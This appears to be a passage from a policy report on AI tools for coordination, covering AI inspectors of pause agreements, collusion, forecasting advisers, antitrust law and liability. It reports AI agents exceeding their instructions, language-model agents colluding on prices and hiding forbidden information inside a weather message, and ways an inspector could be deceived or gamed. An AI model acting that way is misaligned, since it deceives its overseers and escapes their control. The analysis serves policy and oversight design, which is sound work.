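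These arrangements are voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* observes. Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, which is also its business partner. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should hold both roles.

The published terms give people access and don't mention an AI inspector. These people can't delete what they remember, so Anthropic has to trust them as well as their computers. They also assess each company's risks for the public, and don't check whether two companies are keeping an agreement. But METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the two companies ever agreed to pause, METR would be a natural candidate for inspector because it would already hold confidential information from both.

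In September, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The channel could stop either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it relies on each side to report honestly and gives neither a way to check the other's data centres.

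### How an inspector could fail

A could give the inspector false records. The enclave can sign a hash of the files it reads, which stops A from changing them later but doesn't show that they were genuine. The inspector needs evidence from several sources, so that A would have to forge all of it consistently. For example, 10,000 chips that each draw one kilowatt use 7.2 million kilowatt-hours in a 30-day training run. A can delete that run from its own logs, but the electricity company will still have a meter reading.

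Leaving records out is easier than forging them. If the agreement penalizes proven violations but not incomplete access, A can withhold the relevant files and accept an inconclusive report. The agreement should therefore treat gaps that remain unexplained after a fixed period as a breach. B could abuse this rule by demanding files it doesn't need, which is another reason to settle the questions beforehand.

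Hidden bias is harder to deal with, because attestation can't reveal it. If the model tends to excuse its maker, the enclave will prove only that this model did the inspection. A and B could choose an open model, whose parameters both can examine. But Shumailov and colleagues warn that open models make it easier to prepare attacks in private. A could run its own copy and rewrite its records until the copy missed the violation. If the model is secret, A can't practise on a copy, but B has to trust whoever built it.

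AI agents may also exceed their instructions, as happened at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, so an AI inspector needs strict limits on what it can do as well as what it can reveal.

A and B could measure many of these weaknesses before they rely on the inspector. Each side could hide invented violations in a set of practice records and count how many the inspector finds. If the inspector finds all of 50 hidden violations, they can be about 95% confident that it misses no more than 6% of violations of that kind. But real violations may be of a different kind, because a company that plans to cheat has reason to keep its best method out of the test.

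## Who controls the tools and who answers for their errors

An inspector that helps two AI companies keep a promise to pause would help a cartel just as well. Cartels often collapse because members secretly undercut one another, and the same deterrence condition applies to them. If a member gains $20 million by undercutting undetected and takes a net loss of $30 million if caught, an inspector that catches it slightly more than 40% of the time can hold the cartel together.

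### Tools that help the wrong people cooperate

Forethought lists price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots among the possible uses of coordination tools. It also worries that AI companies could use them to collude against everyone else. Confidential tools are the most dangerous. Coup plotters currently have to approach officers who may betray them, and a matching service that revealed interest only when it was mutual would remove much of that risk.

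Some AI agents collude without a human plan. *AI and collusion* (2026), by the UK's competition regulator, the CMA, describes simulations in which language models set prices for rival sellers and the prices ended up above the competitive level. In another experiment, agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a message about the weather. Collusion is harder with more sellers because each has more to gain by undercutting the rest. If sellers split a market equally, one of two can at most double its sales, but one of five can multiply its sales by up to five. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether differences between agents also disrupt collusion, and the CMA reports that having more agents, or more diverse ones, can reduce the risk.

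Forethought replies that somebody will build these tools anyway because they are so useful, and that careful people who start early can influence which versions appear. This is convincing for negotiation and matching software, which businesses will pay for, but much less so for confidential inspection. Forethought doubts that commercial incentives will be enough there, and wants charities and governments to help pay. So confidential inspection tools, which would be especially useful to a cartel, might not exist for years without the effort Forethought recommends.

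Forethought also argues that some designs favour defence, such as group facilitation that everybody can watch. A good test is whether an agreement would survive if outsiders knew about it. Two AI companies could publish the terms of a pause and keep only their logs secret, whereas a price cartel or a coup plot depends on secrecy. An inspection service could therefore refuse to check any agreement that isn't on a public register, but conspirators could avoid the service by running an open model in a rented enclave. Forethought considers it an open question which versions of these tools, if any, are reliably good.

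### Tools that find loopholes

Forethought's "charter tech" would read an organisation's rules, predict who would gain power under them, look for ways to abuse them and suggest safer wording. A treaty body could use it on its voting rules, but a government that wanted to paralyse the treaty body could use it on the same rules.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) suggests that language models could help find loopholes in regulations. Its experiments used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, to test whether models would rediscover loopholes that institutions had already closed in real regulations. The model recovered over half of the historical amendments. It may have read about some of them in training, since both the loopholes and the fixes were public.

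Suppose a law has ten loopholes and an AI tool finds six, which the legislature closes. An attacker with the same tool would find nothing new, but one whose tool has different blind spots and a 60% chance of finding each loophole would, on average, find two or three of the remaining four.

The study proposes testing draft laws, which a legislature can do before anyone can exploit them. Once a law is in force, an attacker can use a loophole the next day, while an amendment may take a year. Forethought wants charter tech to be widely available, but for existing rules it would be safer to let the institution use it first and give it time to fix the loopholes.

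### Who can afford the best answers

Hedge funds already buy AI forecasts, and a founder of Preseen told Hürriyet Daily News that AI systems will soon dominate prediction markets and that ordinary investors will then be too late to profit. He was also "a little bit scared" that Russia or China might have better systems. Forethought's worry that the rich will outmanoeuvre everybody else applies to forecasts as well as to automated analysis of public sources.

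For now, money buys a fairly small advantage in forecasting, judging by the cheap bot that won the Metaculus Cup. Unequal access also does less harm in some uses than in others. A rich funder's better pandemic forecast takes nothing from a poor funder, but in a negotiation one side gets a better price at the other's expense, as in Anthropic's marketplace test.

| Remedy | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
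| A public body runs the tool | Small groups don't have to pay | The operator sees what they ask and can cut them off |
| Developers publish open models | Anyone can examine the model, and nobody can withdraw it | Users still pay for computing, and nobody can stop misuse |
| A company sells to everybody | The company can watch for misuse | The company sets the price and chooses its customers |

Public provision of forecasts looks affordable. At $3 per forecast, giving 200 research groups 1,000 forecasts each would cost $600,000 a year. This suits questions that the groups don't mind revealing. Parties that need to check a mediator for bias have more reason to want an open model, although an open model doesn't give a poor country as much computing power as a rich country has. To offset this, negotiators could agree on equal computing budgets for their delegates.

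### Ten advisers that make the same mistake

Suppose a health ministry asks ten AI advisers whether a new virus is spreading between people. Each is wrong 20% of the time, and the ministry follows the majority. Its risk of reaching the wrong answer depends on whether the advisers make the same mistakes.

| Advisers' errors | Chance that at least six of the ten are wrong |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.6% |
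| Partly shared | 10% |
| Completely shared | 20% |

In the middle row, there is a 10% chance of a flaw that misleads all ten advisers, such as a false article they have all read. Otherwise, each adviser has an independent 11% chance of being wrong, so each one's overall error rate is still 20%. Adding more advisers would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared flaw.

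Unanimous advice can be especially misleading. If the ministry starts out undecided and the errors are independent, ten identical answers make the odds about a million to one (4¹⁰ to 1) in favor of the answer being right. If all ten advisers are copies of one model, the odds are only 4 to 1.

Real AI systems seem to share some errors but not all. In Metaculus's spring tournament, a team of ten bots did better than its best member, so the bots can't all have made the same mistakes. But when GPT-4.5 could see market prices, its forecasts followed them almost exactly. Ten advisers that did this would all repeat the market's errors. People also share errors, as they did about AI progress, so replacing the ten AI advisers with ten people wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

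The ministry could use old questions to measure how often its advisers are wrong together. If two advisers are each wrong on 20% of questions, both should be wrong on about 4% if their errors are independent, and on 20% if they always fail together. The ministry could then choose advisers that rarely fail together, and hide the market price from some of them.

### Trusting the advice too much

Forethought warns that people who trust these tools too much will make bad decisions, but it cites no study of how often this happens. In Anthropic's marketplace test, most people failed to notice a weaker delegate. This is only suggestive, because the test didn't measure whether they would have rejected bad advice.

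Following an AI adviser is often sensible, which makes the problem harder. Suppose a funder's staff are right on 70% of both ordinary and unusual questions, while an AI system is right on 80% of ordinary questions but only 60% of unusual ones. If one question in ten is unusual, staff who always follow the AI system will be right 78% of the time. But they will do worse on the unusual questions, which probably include those about new catastrophic risks.

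Forethought suggests that the tool should warn users when it has a weak record on the kind of question they are asking, and that developers should publish where it does badly. People also need to remain able to disagree with the tool. If organisations stop paying people to forecast, fewer people will be able to catch an error that all the models share. A founder of FutureSearch says the company's own superforecaster knows his job isn't secure in the medium term.

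### Warnings that change what they predict

A warning about a laboratory may make the laboratory safer, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the rain. Suppose the chance of a leak is 60% if nobody expects one, and each percentage point in a published forecast lowers it by half a point. If the published probability is *p*, the true chance becomes 0.6 − 0.5*p*.

| Published forecast | Chance of a leak after publication | Expected Brier score |
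|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.60 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.90 |

A 40% chance of a leak is the only forecast that is still correct after publication. Forecasting 100% prevents the most leaks and gets the worst score, though people may stop listening after a few such warnings. Even a forecaster who cares only about the score has a reason to be slightly dishonest, because publishing 42.5% gives the best (lowest) expected score, although the true chance is then about 39%.

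A forecast can also make itself true. In the stag hunt between two AI companies, each prefers to go slowly only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If both believe a published forecast that gives the rival a 40% chance of going slowly, both race, whereas a forecast of 60% leads both to go slowly. Either forecast would seem to have been on the right side of 50%, so a good score wouldn't reveal that the 40% forecast had caused the race. A warning that a bank or a food supply is about to fail can cause a panic in the same way.

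One remedy is to publish two forecasts, one for what happens if officials act and one for what happens if they don't, and score the one whose condition comes true. Forecasters can also give a warning privately to the people able to act and publish only its hash, which later proves that they didn't change it. This avoids panic and doesn't show attackers which laboratory is vulnerable, though the warning can still affect the outcome. But the public can't see whether anybody acted. A fixed publication date would limit how long officials could ignore a warning without the public knowing.

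### Advisers with other interests

Suppose a government asks an AI company's model whether that company's next system is dangerous. The company trained the model and has an interest in the answer. The government could test whether the model favours its maker by asking 200 questions about the company's systems, then asking them again with a rival's name in place of the company's. If the model consistently gives its maker's systems a lower chance of an accident, the difference measures the bias. The test will miss a bias that favours all AI companies equally, such as a general reluctance to recommend regulation.

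Independent suppliers can also have conflicts of interest. Mantic's forecasts inform some customers' trading decisions, and the company has also worked for the British government. Nothing suggests that it has misused either relationship, but a government's questions can be valuable to traders. For example, a trader could profit from learning that a ministry had suddenly asked for ten forecasts about a ban on chip exports. Suppliers that serve both traders and governments could keep the two kinds of work separate and tell governments who their other customers are.

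A reader of Forethought's proposal asked who would control the "coordination layer", where systems present the choices and settle the agreements. The reader expected whoever controls this layer to gain more power than whoever makes the models. A mediator that selects which of a hundred possible deals two companies see has a lot of influence, even if both are free to refuse. The companies could reduce this influence by having a second mediator search for deals and comparing the results.

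### Whether AI companies may agree to slow down

Laws against cartels may also forbid AI labs from agreeing to pause. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat price-fixing and agreements to limit output as illegal per se, without considering the justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might see a pause as a limit on output. Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be an acceptable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

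Felstead compares several designs for a pause that begins when a model fails a safety test:

- If each company decides for itself, there is little legal risk, but rivals can carry on.
- If each company has its own contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. One company's failed test can still stop another's work, however.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, the legal risk is much greater.

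The commitments and inspections that make a pause credible would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). They allege that the companies agreed to slow development, and they cite Amodei's call for coordinated pacing, which executives at rival companies endorsed. Plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can recover three times their losses. If each company in the first payoff table expected to lose 5 points in court for joining a pause, a penalty for racing would have to exceed 20 points instead of 15 to make pausing worthwhile.

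An agreement's wording may help it in court. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts a joint promise to slow down with a joint promise to fund safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second promise looks much better to a court, but it leaves each company free to race. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, goes further in Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, arguing that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output. The payoff table supports him, since two slow companies expect 90 points between them and two racers expect 60, though a judge might not accept such speculative figures.

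### An exemption, guidance or a law

In July 2026, Senators Schiff and Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill that would give companies a defence if they were sued for agreeing to delay or limit AI development. The agreement would have to be meant to reduce certain dangers, including help with biological weapons and loss of human control. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand and, if sued, prove that they had acted in good faith and almost solely for that purpose. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase those dangers overall.

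The requirement about purpose may be hard to meet, because a company that has fallen behind gains from a pause whether or not it cares about safety. The bill would also keep companies' notices secret from the public, which keeps dangerous details from spreading but makes it harder for outsiders to spot a cartel.

The head of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thinks such companies want protection from new competitors. OpenAI's top lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance.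 The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) complains that the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into new guidelines.

Companies face fewer legal obstacles when they share only warnings or epistemic tools than when they agree to pause development. In 2014, the two US antitrust agencies stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to cause problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this statement a useful model, but notes that it doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development.

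Felstead notes that a law ordering companies to stop at certain danger levels would largely remove the problem, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. This is a strong legal argument for the speed limits Amodei proposed. But Congress would have to act first, and one group can't make that happen by building a good prototype.

European competition law poses a similar obstacle to an agreed AI pause. DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) reports that the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in 2021 for colluding to limit the use of emissions-cutting technology. The carmakers could have cleaned exhaust better than the law required but agreed not to compete on it. An AI pause would hold back a danger rather than a safety improvement, but according to EU Reporter, the EU treaty specifically mentions limits on technical development, and a pause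 is such a limit.

### One mediator for several rivals

Competition law may also apply to a neutral AI mediator. Rivals sometimes collude by giving secrets to a common supplier, which the UK's Competition and Markets Authority calls hub-and-spoke collusion. Two companies that give their confidential plans to the same AI mediator create the same structure, even if the mediator never discloses them.

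In American cases over software that recommends hotel room rates, one appeals court revived a suit against casino hotels in Atlantic City, while another upheld the dismissal of a similar suit in Las Vegas. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), both rulings depended on whether the software pools competitors' private information. A neutral mediator is appealing mainly because it pools such information. Research groups that compare project lists face little legal risk, since they aren't fixing prices, but AI companies would need legal advice before their delegates talked.

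| | EU | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals agree to slow development | Law specifically bans limits on technical development | May be illegal per se | Law bans agreements that restrict competition |
| Rivals share secrets through one AI system | Can be illegal without a formal agreement | Depends largely on whether it pools private data | Indirect exchange can be illegal |
| Supplier of the system | Liable if it knowingly helps a cartel | Justice Department has sued and settled with one | Liable if it passes secrets between rivals |

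UK companies risk fines of up to 10% of annual turnover. DLA Piper's *Algorithm to Advantage* also raises the question of whether EU law requires AI suppliers to block requests for help with collusion, just as they already filter hate speech.

### Privacy and the right to reply

An inspector that reads staff messages also has to comply with privacy law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a machine that reads personal data is processing it, so deleting the messages afterwards doesn't remove the need for a legal basis. HSF Kramer explains that the EU's AI Act applies alongside separate rules on data protection, competition, civil liability and product safety. Company A could leave personal messages out of the inspection, but they may contain the best evidence.

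Forethought thinks continuous access to public institutions' internal data would probably require new legislation. It suggests starting with American inspectors general, who already have legal access to their agencies' records. An AI tool could help them check whether documents an agency withheld qualify for secrecy.

Deleting data protects privacy but can make mistakes harder to correct. If the inspector wrongly accuses A and then deletes everything, nobody can find out why. A should keep its own copy of the files, and the inspector should keep a hash of them, so a court can later confirm that A hasn't changed them. To reduce the risk of defaming somebody, Forethought also proposes a right of rebuttal that would let the accused submit more data to the AI system.

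### Who pays for a wrong warning

The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible if an AI agent they use does something illegal. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department issued guidance on 3 December based on existing law, and that the department expects companies to have strong internal controls but won't act as a "general regulator" of AI.

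An honest but mistaken warning is harder to deal with, because being wrong isn't in itself illegal. The way a court divides the costs will affect when suppliers give warnings. If a false warning costs a supplier *F* and a missed one costs it *M*, the supplier does best to warn when the chance of the danger exceeds

*F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Suppose a false alarm does $10 million of harm and a missed danger does $990 million. Society would want a warning whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. But if the tool's supplier has only $10 million to lose in either case, it will wait until the probability passes 50%. If it can be sued for false alarms but not for missed dangers, it has no financial reason to warn at all.

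Courts can't tell from one event whether a probability was wrong. A supplier that put the chance of an outbreak at 5% may have done good work even if the outbreak happens. It would be fairer to judge the supplier's conduct, for example whether it ignored an obvious source or hid a poor record on similar questions. That would require suppliers to keep logs of what their systems read and which model they used.

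No one could sue a tool's supplier after human extinction, and the worst catastrophes short of it would bankrupt any supplier before it had paid for the damage. A regulator would therefore have to act beforehand. It could plant invented warning signs in a supplier's test data and fine the supplier if its tool missed more than an agreed share of them.
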